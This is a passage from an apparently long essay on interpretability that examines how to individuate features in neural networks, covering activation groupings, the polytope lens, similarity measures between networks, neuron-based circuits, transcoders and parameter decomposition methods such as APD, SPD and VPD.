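If we treat activations as marks, the rule that values within 0.15 are the same fails the disjointness condition, because 0.1 belongs both with 0 and with 0.2. The strict criterion satisfies disjointness but not finite differentiation, because a measurement with any error leaves countless other values possible. Bins also fail finite differentiation, because although a value of exactly 0.15 belongs to only one bin, a measurement with any error can't rule out the bin next to it.

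An imprecise measurement can tell two characters apart if the gap between their ranges is wide enough. For example, if one character covers 0 to 0.1 and another covers 0.2 to 0.3, a measurement with an error below 0.05 always rules out at least one of them. Digital circuits have such gaps by design. A common family of chips treats inputs below 0.8 volts as 0 and those above 2 volts as 1, and properly designed circuits keep steady signals out of the range between. Shea's comparison with a computer therefore works only for networks that have similar gaps.

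It is more useful to group activations by the differences that later layers can detect despite everything else that varies in an activation. Early activations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, hardly distinguish a line 42 letters long from one of 43, so these two lengths aren't distinct characters in Goodman's sense. We could instead group a simulated network's activations by their exact stored values. If the computer stores each activation as a 16-bit number, it has at most 65,536 possible values, and these meet both of Goodman's conditions. But they are products of rounding, and a network that stored more digits would behave almost identically.

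The grouping can also depend on the inputs. Mistral's activations for the days of the week form separate groups, which could serve as seven characters. But if we include enough phrases such as "very late on Monday", the gaps between the groups may close, although the network hasn't changed.

### Linear regions

ReLU networks have another source of exact boundaries, because each neuron switches at a threshold from zero to a linear rule. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) propose using these thresholds to divide activation space into polytopes, which are regions with flat sides. They label each polytope with a code that lists which later neurons are on or off.

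The readers from the earlier examples, y = ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1) and z = ReLU(a₁ − a₂), divide the plane into four regions:

| Activation | y | z | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1 | 2 | On, on |
| (3, 0) | 2 | 3 | On, on |
| (0, 2) | 1 | 0 | On, off |
| (0.5, 0.2) | 0 | 0.3 | Off, on |
| (0, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | Off, off |

Having the same code is transitive, so the regions are equivalence classes. Activations in the same region can still have different effects, since (2, 0) and (3, 0) share a code but produce different values of y and z. They share the rule that determines those values. Wherever both readers are on, adding 0.5 to a₁ raises y and z by 0.5 each. Where only y is on, the same change raises y alone, provided it is too small to turn z on. We can therefore use regions to find where a given change has a constant effect, which helps if we want to identify features with changes.

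There are far too many regions. N neurons have up to 2^N codes, which for 300 neurons is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The true number is often smaller (for example, 300 lines divide a plane into at most 45,151 pieces), but it grows very quickly with the number of dimensions. *On polytopes* argues that it is intractable to list the regions of a real network or to understand them all. It criticises a paper for advertising a method whose running time is linear in the number of regions, because there are too many regions for even linear time to be practical.

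However, Sharkey points out in an online comment that the linear rules can't be arbitrary, because neighbouring regions have similar ones. Crossing a single boundary turns one neuron on or off and leaves the rest of the rule unchanged. Black and colleagues therefore suggest that a feature is a group of nearby regions with similar rules. This makes the number of features manageable but brings back the original difficulty. If codes that differ in one place count as close enough, 000 matches 001 and 001 matches 011, but 000 doesn't match 011.

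Black and colleagues tested three predictions, one of which was that small regions of activation space have a single meaning even where neurons or directions have several. When they grouped similar activations in GPT-2 and the image classifier InceptionV1, most groups did have one meaning, such as a type of animal or strings of DNA. Grouping the on-off codes also worked. One group in GPT-2 contained "http" and "https", and another contained terms for groups of patients in medical trials. But directions found with a standard statistical method also mostly had one meaning, and kept it across many regions. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer regions to directions.

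They also predicted that more boundaries would separate images of different classes than images of the same class. To test this, they counted the places where two images' codes differed and divided that count by the distance between the images' activations. In InceptionV1, boundaries were denser between images of different classes, especially in layers near the output. The difference was small but far larger than chance would produce, and it didn't appear in an untrained network.

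The remaining prediction was that stretching or shrinking an activation would change the predicted class where boundaries were dense. This was only partly right. Boundaries were densest about halfway between the activation and zero, but stretching activations often changed the class even though it crossed few boundaries. For instance, scaling up the activation for a cougar image made the network classify the image as a cheetah.

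The comparison with untrained networks matters because every ReLU network has linear regions, even one with random weights. The existence of a region is not evidence that the network has learned anything, though the arrangement of the boundaries can be. Many language models replace ReLUs with smooth functions that blur the boundaries, and attention multiplies activations from different positions together. Black and colleagues don't resolve either complication and say they aren't sure the approach is worth the effort.

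### Distances instead of classes

We could also stop trying to form classes and say how different two activations are. Shea suggests a step in this direction, called processing topography analysis, which measures the space between activations by the difference it makes to the next layer. A large distance may hardly matter in one part of activation space, while a much smaller one matters a lot in another. Shea gives no formula, but it is easy to write one for the effects in the strict criterion:

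d(h, h′) = √(average over contexts c of ‖F(h, c) − F(h′, c)‖²)

As before, F(h, c) is everything the rest of the network computes from the activation h in the context c. If we count only the readers y and z, the activations (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) have the effects (1, 2), (1, 0) and (1, 0), respectively. In activation space, (1, 1) is 1.41 from both (2, 0) and (0, 2). Measured by effects, it is 2 from (2, 0) and identical to (0, 2).

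A distance of 0 means that two activations have the same effects in every context that counts towards the average, so the measure agrees with the strict criterion in the limiting case. It also limits how far a chain of small differences can lead, because

d(h, h″) ≤ d(h, h′) + d(h′, h″)

If each step is at most 0.15, two steps add up to at most 0.3. We no longer have to treat 0 and 0.2 as the same just because both are close to 0.1, and we can still say how large the error would be if we did.

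The formula requires choosing how to combine differences across contexts and where in the network to compare effects. If the effects of two activations differ by 1 in one context out of a thousand and are identical in the rest, their distance is only about 0.03. Averaging this way is reasonable for describing typical behaviour, but it could miss a rare trigger, so the largest difference is a better measure when looking for one.

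Shea's own procedure turns the differences back into classes. The researcher sets a threshold for what counts as a large effect, divides the activation space wherever a small movement has an effect above that threshold, and adjusts the threshold until there are about as many regions as there were clusters. The result can show that a boundary belongs elsewhere, but it can't confirm the number of clusters, because the researcher used that number to set the threshold. Shea also lets the likely contents of the clusters influence the final division, and presents the procedure as a suggestion for others to test.

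If we give up classes, we can no longer ask how many features a network has or whether two inputs share one, only how far apart their activations are. Those distances may be all we need to predict what a network will do. But if we use a feature for vowels in an explanation, we have to specify which activations it covers.

### The same content in different networks

Distances were at the centre of a long dispute about whether different networks can represent the same thing. In early work, the philosopher Paul Churchland described an activation as a point whose position on each axis shows how strongly some property is present. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that networks with different numbers of neurons could then never represent the same thing. For example, a space with axes for "wet" and "drinkable" can't represent quite the same thing as one with a further axis for "H₂O". If people's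 brains differ in this way, it is hard to see how two people could have the same thought.

In 1998, Churchland replied that what an activation represents depends on its position relative to other meaningful activations and on its causal relations to the world. On this view, the axes no longer matter. If red is close to orange and far from blue in two networks, the networks can represent red in the same way even if one has three hidden neurons and the other has ten.

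Churchland relied on experiments by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, who trained networks to sort 627 colour samples into five colours. They measured the distance between the hidden activations for every pair of samples, then calculated how well these distances correlated between networks. Townsend describes this as an ordinary correlation, while Shea describes it as a comparison of the pairs' rank order. According to Townsend, who repeated the experiments with similar results, the correlation was above 0.9 for networks with the same input format. It was also about 0.9 between networks with different numbers of hidden neurons, as long as they had at least three. The distances between the inputs correlated only weakly with those in the hidden layer, so the similarity between networks didn't simply come from the pattern in the inputs.

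Fodor and Lepore objected in 1999 that it makes no sense to call two contents similar unless we can say what would make them identical. Shea replies that identical contents would get a perfect score on the test, which is possible in principle even if separately trained networks never reach it.

That answers the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't turn high scores into sameness. Suppose the distances in network A have a correlation of 0.9 with those in B, and B's have a correlation of 0.9 with those in C. The correlation between A and C could be as low as

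0.9 × 0.9 − √((1 − 0.9²)(1 − 0.9²)) = 0.62

So a rule that networks share their contents if they correlate at 0.9 wouldn't be transitive either.

Townsend's experiments show that a high score can also hide large differences. Townsend trained networks to recognise people from photographs, using one set with 10 people and another with 15, and compared their hidden layers across all images, across the average activation for each person, and across images of the same person.

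| What the distances connect | 80 hidden neurons, 10 people | 80 hidden neurons, 15 people | 5–25 hidden neurons, 10 people | 5–25 hidden neurons, 15 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Averages for each person | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Images of the same person | 0.66 | 0.87 | Below 0.1 | 0.23 |

The smaller networks agreed well by Laakso and Cottrell's measure, but their arrangements of the different people had almost nothing in common. The agreement was probably high because the networks all put images of the same person close together and images of different people far apart, which alone can produce a high correlation across all the images. The smaller networks were also accurate, so a network doesn't need a particular arrangement of faces to recognise them.

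This result separates Shea's view from Churchland's. For Shea, the arrangement of clusters helps to identify them but isn't part of their content, so two small networks could both have a vehicle for the same person. For Churchland, the networks' representations of that person would differ because they stand in different relations to the representations of everyone else. Measuring the distance by effects on the final answer wouldn't settle the dispute, because accurate networks would give almost exactly the same answers whatever their hidden layers were like. A useful comparison would have to measure effects before the final answer, or use a task for which the arrangement matters, such as judging which faces look alike.

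### Coordinates instead of values

Perhaps we don't need to decide whether 0 and 0.1 are the same. Temperatures of 20 and 21 degrees are two values of one feature of the weather. We could likewise identify a feature with a coordinate, meaning a rule that assigns a number to every activation, and let its value vary freely.

This requires a criterion for when two coordinates are the same. A natural one is that each value of one corresponds to exactly one value of the other, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. This relation is transitive, and it doesn't require any two activations to be alike. When the reader y is above its threshold, the relevant coordinate is the total, a₁ + a₂. Twice the total is the same coordinate, but a₁ alone isn't, because activations with the same a₁ can have different totals.

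We can use effects to work out how many coordinates we need. The Jacobian is a table of the rates at which each output changes as each input changes, and its rank is the number of independent ways small changes to the input can affect the output. For y and z, the rank is 2 where both readers are on, 1 where only one is on, and 0 where neither is. The number of coordinates therefore depends on the network and the region we are looking at, not on a trained dictionary.

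But the rank doesn't determine which coordinates to use. Where both readers are on, we can describe the activation by a₁ and a₂, by their sum and difference, or by a distance and an angle. We might prefer the sum and difference because y depends only on the sum and z only on the difference. That is a good reason if y and z are themselves meaningful units, but if they are an arbitrary choice of axes for the next layer, we still have to decide which coordinates to use there.

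We also still need a tolerance. Suppose we shrink the weights of z to 0.001 and −0.001. The rank is still 2, but a unit change along the direction (0.71, −0.71) now affects z by only 0.0014, while a unit change along (0.71, 0.71) affects y by 1.41. The smaller effect is easy to ignore here because it is a thousand times weaker. But if a network's effects declined steadily from 1.41 to 0.0014 over hundreds of directions, the number of coordinates would depend on the cut-off we chose.

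Coordinates also change what it means to share a feature. Every activation has a value on every coordinate, so a French text and a German text both have a value for "how French the text is". To say that only the French text has the feature, we again have to choose a cutoff in a continuous range. Still, coordinates suit the feature manifolds described earlier, since a researcher can treat the number of characters in a line as one feature without deciding how many values it has.

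### Whether vehicles are determinate

All of these proposals leave some choice to the researcher, which may mean there is no fact about where one vehicle ends and another begins. Mace makes this argument about brains in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*. Some philosophers hold that a neural pattern is real, even though what it represents is partly a matter of interpretation. Their best evidence is that neuroscientists can find the same pattern again at another time, in another animal or with another method. Mace replies that this evidence presupposes a standard for what counts as the same pattern.

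Neuroscience has no single standard for when two patterns of neural activity count as the same. Researchers can make neurons that were active during some behaviour glow green, then look for the same group later. They could identify the group by the neurons' positions, their connections to each other or the places they send signals to. They could compare sequences of electrical spikes from one neuron by their exact timing or just their average rate. Goodman warned that two things are only ever similar in some respect, and we can't determine from the measurements which respect matters.

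Mace considers three ways to avoid relying on re-identification. We could build a better instrument, but we'd have to know which patterns are real to check that it finds them. We could look for a law connecting vehicles with something measurable, but we'd already have to know the vehicles to test it. Or we could manipulate a pattern and observe the effects, but current methods are too coarse to show exactly which part of the pattern caused them.

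Neuroscientists smooth and average their recordings to make patterns comparable. Mace defends this practice and adapts Shea's four requirements to describe when it is done well. But she doesn't think it shows that the resulting patterns are the brain's own vehicles. Averaging can lump together patterns that the brain treats differently, or produce a pattern that the brain never uses.

Part of this argument doesn't apply to artificial networks. We can record every activation and rerun the same input with a single number changed, so coarse interventions aren't the obstacle they are in brains. We can also compare activations by their downstream effects, but we still have to choose which effects to compare and how large a difference to tolerate.

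A pragmatist can reply that these choices are harmless if we state them. Suppose we want to predict an output that ranges from 0 to 1 by dividing the range into equal groups and using the middle of each group as our prediction. We need two groups to keep the error within 0.25 and ten to keep it within 0.05. Both divisions are correct for their purpose, and there needn't be a further fact about whether the network really has two values or ten. This fits the pluralist view of Williams and colleagues.

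The pragmatist doesn't have to accept every grouping. Even after we fix the effects and the tolerance, a grouping can fail on new inputs. Some groupings also depend much less on the tolerance than others. If activations occur only between 0 and 0.1 and between 0.9 and 1, any tolerance from 0.1 up to just below 0.8 gives the same two groups. If they occur everywhere between 0 and 1, no tolerance smaller than the whole range sorts them into classes. A realist could reasonably say that the division is in the network itself in the first case but not the second.

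Mace could still object that the gap exists only in the measure we chose. In the earlier example with two tokens, (2, 0) and (1, 1) would count as one vehicle if we compared probabilities and as two if we compared the next layer.

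## Using fixed parts of the network: neurons and weight components

How we group activations depends on the inputs we collect, the effects we compare and the error we allow. A trained network's neurons and weights don't depend on these choices, and they are the same for every input. If features were neurons or pieces of the weights, we could take the list of features from the network, and the list would stay the same however much activations varied.

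### Features of the activations and features of the model

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay from the research organisation Apollo Research, argues against looking for features in activations alone. It distinguishes features of the activations, which capture patterns in the numbers at one layer, from features of the model, which the network's computations use. An SAE could describe a layer's activations well without finding anything the network uses.

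This can happen in several ways. Training data contain far more patterns than a network can learn to use. For example, if every input (x, y) lies on a complicated curve, the activations will lie on a curve too, even if the network treats x and y as unrelated. When a network does use a curve, it might use 100 directions, spaced closely where precision matters, while an SAE covers the same curve with 500 different directions. A sparse dictionary may also list red squares and red circles as separate items even if later layers read colour and shape independently.

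Activations also contain by-products of computation. Suppose ten neurons together approximate x², and the next layer uses only the weighted sum that comes close to x². The ten activations also vary in ways that have no effect, and the activations alone don't show which sum the next layer uses. In the network that compares pairs of shapes, for example, everything downstream depends on h₁ + h₂, but an SAE would probably list h₁ and h₂ separately because they are never active together.

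In the comments, one reader objected that interventions can already expose a pattern that exists only in the data, because changing it won't affect the output. That works for patterns the network ignores, but changing a direction that merely lies close to one the network uses will also affect the output. Another reader argued that a dictionary can be useful even if it divides up the right features differently from the model. The response was that neurons already meet this standard, since they reproduce the activations exactly and every feature is some combination of them, so the whole task is to find the right combination. The reader agreed that this was a fair point, but replied that concepts such as "red" and "square" are much harder to recognise in raw neuron activations. A third objection was that we can't determine from the weights alone whether a network is safe. If the weights separate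 A from B, we still have to look at inputs to find out what A and B are.

These are good reasons to keep studying activations, but they don't help us choose between two dictionaries that describe one layer equally well. Making that choice requires information about later computation, which end-to-end SAEs use to some extent. The essay also suggests decomposing the weights directly. It doesn't recommend single neurons, because it counts examining them in isolation as another activation-based method.

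### The return of neurons

Neurons are less arbitrary than most coordinates. We can rotate the coordinates of the residual stream and undo the rotation in the weights that follow without changing the network's behavior. This fails inside an MLP, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. For example, if two neurons receive 3 and −1, a ReLU turns (3, −1) into (3, 0). If we instead rotate the axes by 45 degrees, apply the ReLU and rotate back, we get (1, 1).

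Researchers set neurons aside anyway because many respond to several unrelated things, which *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features* (2023) calls mixed selectivity. Neurons also seemed to make explanations much longer. In the work on subject-verb agreement described earlier, explaining a small model's performance took far more neurons than SAE latents.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, trace much of this gap to how researchers had measured it. Earlier comparisons used the numbers that an MLP writes to the residual stream, each of which mixes the contributions of many neurons. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on four sentence patterns, such as "The athlete that the managers", after which the verb should be "like" and not "likes":

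1. On 300 pairs of sentences, estimate how much each neuron contributes to the gap between the logits of the right and wrong verb forms.
2. Keep the k neurons that contribute most. These are the circuit.
3. On new sentences, set all the other neurons to their average values and measure the gap.
4. Do the reverse, setting only the circuit's neurons to their averages.

A perfect circuit would preserve the whole gap in step 3 and leave none of it in step 4. Switching from MLP outputs to neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating effects, which treats the nonlinear steps as linear and needs only one backward pass, eliminated the remaining difference between neurons and SAEs. Circuits of about 200 neurons then scored close to perfect on both tests.

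The same method found 257 important neurons when the model named the capital of the state containing Dallas. Arora and colleagues used automatic descriptions of these neurons to pick out 23 and sort them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, scaling a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

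This is strong evidence that a short list of neurons can control a behaviour, but weaker evidence that each neuron is a feature. Two hundred neurons may be enough to control the behaviour in four sentence patterns and still have unrelated effects in other texts. Some of the groups also changed the answer only after the researchers multiplied the neurons' activations by a chosen factor between −4 and 4, which may have pushed the activations outside their natural range.

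### Learned features that copy neurons

A transcoder is a model trained to predict an MLP's output from its input, using a few items (latents) at a time from a large learned dictionary. Researchers often trace computations through transcoders because neurons seem too hard to interpret. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that many transcoder latents are close copies of single neurons.

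They compared each latent's read direction with each neuron's read direction, and likewise for write directions. A latent matched a neuron if both cosine similarities were above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7. They counted each neuron as two units because neurons in these models can have positive or negative activations and respond to a different input direction in each case.

Across 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, matching latents were uncommon in the dictionaries but very active. In the late layers of the smallest Gemma model (1 billion parameters), they made up 5.9% of the dictionary and 57.9% of all latent activations. In the largest (27 billion), the figures were 37.1% and 82.8%. Matching latents were much less common in early layers.

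Latents that matched a neuron were also the most reproducible. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B with different random seeds. With 32,000 latents, about 9,800 recurred in the second run, and 7,600 of those matched a neuron. With a million latents, only 22,000 recurred, and about half of those matched a neuron. They also compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the original MLP, which describe how each responds to small changes in its input. The similarity was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder and for the matching latents alone, but only 0.05 for all the other latents.

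However, transcoder latents did capture some things that single neurons did not. The researchers looked for the latent and the neuron that best detected each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The best latent activated most strongly on the phrase itself for 75.6% of the phrases, while the best neuron almost never did. Gemma 3 4B used three neurons that each had several meanings to translate the Russian word for "red". Transcoder latents that combined two to four neurons picked out "red" more cleanly. It is unclear how many of these cleaner latents the model itself uses.

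At their highest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder latents, but they were noticeably harder to interpret when the test included weaker activations. If a researcher keeps only the 50 or so most active neurons in a layer, those neurons are therefore easier to interpret partly because the cut-off excludes weaker activations.

A fixed list of neurons can also be too fine, as with h₁ and h₂ in the shape-comparing network, or too coarse, as with "red", where each neuron combines several things we might want to separate.

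### Splitting the weights into parts

The network's weights contain everything it has learned to do, but they don't come divided into units. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to divide them. Their example is a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The fact might involve many neurons in several layers, but it should correspond to one set of changes to the weights. Removing that set should affect the output only when the network uses the fact.

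Requiring the parts to add up to the original weights isn't enough to determine what the parts are. Suppose a weight matrix passes on a two-number activation unchanged. We could split it into one part that passes on the first number and another that passes on the second. We could equally split it into one part that passes on the component along the diagonal (0.71, 0.71) and another that passes on the component along the diagonal (0.71, −0.71). If every input has the form (a, 0) or (0, b), each input needs only one part under the first split but both parts under the second. That is a reason to prefer the first split, but it depends on the inputs as well as the weights.

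Attribution-based parameter decomposition turns this into a training procedure. It treats all the weights as one long list, θ, and learns parts P₁, P₂ and so on, each the same length as θ. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much every part contributes to the output, then runs the network with only the k highest-scoring parts. There are three losses:

- Faithfulness penalizes the squared difference between θ and P₁ + P₂ + ….
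- Minimality penalizes any difference between the original output and the output from the k chosen parts.
- Simplicity penalizes the sum of |s|^p over the singular values s of the chosen parts' matrices, where p is between 0 and 1.

A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it acts along each of its independent directions. A rank-one matrix, the simplest kind of nonzero matrix, has only one nonzero singular value and can be written as uvᵀ. Given an activation h, it outputs u scaled by v · h, so it reads from direction v and writes to direction u.

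Braun and colleagues tested the method on toy networks where they knew what the parts should be. In the network that stores five features in two dimensions, it found one part per feature. The parts' average cosine similarity with the correct weights was 0.998, but they were about 11% too short. Standard matrix methods could have found at most two parts. This small case was hard to train, but a larger one, with 40 features in ten dimensions, gave a similar result.

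Another network computed x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs using only 50 neurons, too few to give every function its own neuron. The method found a part for each function. When the researchers removed half the parts at random, the output changed little if the part for the active input remained and a lot if it didn't. Some parts also partly computed a second function, which happened more often when the neurons were spread over two layers.

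### Testing whether an input uses a part

Ranking parts by gradients requires the researcher to choose k, and gradients can misjudge effects. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) pursues the same aims in a different way. As *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains, it uses rank-one parts and learns to predict how important each one is. For every part and input, a separate model predicts a number g between 0 and 1. The network then runs with altered weights,

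W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where each m is a random number between that part's g and 1. A part with g = 1 has to stay. A part with g = 0 may stay, disappear or shrink by any amount, and the output should be the same in every case.

Testing different combinations of parts matters because their effects can cancel. If one part adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 5, so both count as used under this rule.

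Random choices may miss the most damaging combinations, so Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, also search for them deliberately. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), has five loss terms:

| Term | What it penalizes |
|---|---|
| Random removal | Changes in the output when unused parts shrink by random amounts |
| Adversarial removal | Changes in the output when unused parts shrink by the most damaging amounts the search can find |
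| Importance | The sum of g^p, so that each input uses few parts |
| Frequency | Parts that many inputs use, with a penalty that grows slightly faster than their use |
| Remainder | The squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the parts |

The frequency term discourages parts that have several functions. Before adding it, the researchers found parts that seemed to do one thing when v · h was strongly positive and something unrelated when it was strongly negative.

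### A whole language model

The largest language model that researchers have decomposed in full this way has four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues split the model's 24 weight matrices, not counting those that convert tokens to and from activations. They allowed up to 38,912 parts, and about 10,000 were still in use after training. The model used an average of 205 parts per token.

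When the researchers varied the number of parts allowed by a factor of eight, the number active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, but transcoder dictionaries for the same model kept growing. The removal test explains the difference. Suppose we replace a part for dogs with one for labradors and one for other dogs, each strong enough to produce the full output alone. When the input is a labrador, the test may leave the other part switched on, and the output will then be twice as large as it should be.

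A part can also span several attention heads, the units into which an attention layer divides its work. One part of the second layer's query weights was in use on 96.7% of tokens, and removing it greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in several heads. Its effect on the logits presumably depends on what those tokens are, like the effects of the copying latents described earlier. Its stable role, looking at recent text, can be described directly from the weights even if its effects on the output differ.

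To demonstrate control, the researchers changed the output of one part of the network so that the model tended to complete emoticons with a surprised face. They picked an easy case, and conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects.

### Use as a matter of degree

The weights are the same for every input, but the parts used differ, and researchers still have to decide when a part counts as used. The model's loss is 2.71 normally, 2.94 with only the parts whose importance value, g, is above 0, and 3.02 with only those above 0.5. The choice of threshold therefore has little effect on loss, although even 2.94 is no better than the model's loss after about 12% of its training. The threshold matters more for interpretation, because a judge model rated the parts as much easier to interpret when the researchers ignored uses with g below 0.1. Bushnaq and colleagues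 accept that importance is continuous and suggest replacing the single value of g with a scale that allows shorter or more detailed descriptions.

The number of parts that remain also depends on how hard we look for damaging combinations. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. The researchers were left with 14 parts when they removed whatever they could without losing this prediction, and 158 when the prediction also had to survive adversarial removal. The smaller set shows some of the main steps but fails the stricter test.

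Even the full decomposition doesn't pass every such test. In a search for damaging combinations of supposedly unused parts, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is the right goal, because an adversary can add up tiny effects from parts that practically never matter. They suggest requiring robustness only to the removals we might want to make. That is sensible, but it means that which parts count as used depends on our purposes.

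They also argue that working with weights avoids the need to choose a baseline for activations, but this is only partly true. Removing the part uvᵀ subtracts (v · h)u from the matrix's output, which is equivalent to setting that contribution to zero. Shrinking parts by many different amounts makes the test less dependent on zero, but it never replaces a contribution with a typical value from another input.

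### More than one way to divide the weights

Five training runs that differed only in their random seeds produced rather different parts. Pairing each part with its closest counterpart in another run gave an average cosine of 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. The figure is low partly because the cosine of two rank-one parts is the product of the cosines of their reading directions and their writing directions, so 0.53 for each would give 0.28. Matching the directions separately gave averages of 0.52 for reading and 0.48 for writing. Transcoders trained to reproduce each MLP's output reached 0.81.

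Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that there may be a range of equally good decompositions. As with SAEs, agreement between runs wouldn't prove that the parts are the network's own, but without that agreement we can't say that the weights divide into a single set of parts.

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) treat a weight matrix as having many possible decompositions and use activations to choose among them. They train a sparse dictionary on activations while splitting the matrix into rank-one parts, so that each latent also switches one part on or off. The parts have to reproduce the output of that matrix rather than that of the whole network, which makes training practical in larger models. The paper applies the method to a single matrix in Qwen-3-8B.

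In Gemma-2-2B, a judge model could tell which of five texts didn't belong with a part's examples 62% of the time, compared with 20%, or chance level, for VPD. But to get these results, Cao and colleagues dropped the requirement that unused parts be removable in any combination, after finding that it had mixed or harmful effects. Their parts also depend on a dictionary of activations whose size they chose in advance. For the matrix in Qwen, the dictionary had 36,864 latents, with an average of 32 active at a time.
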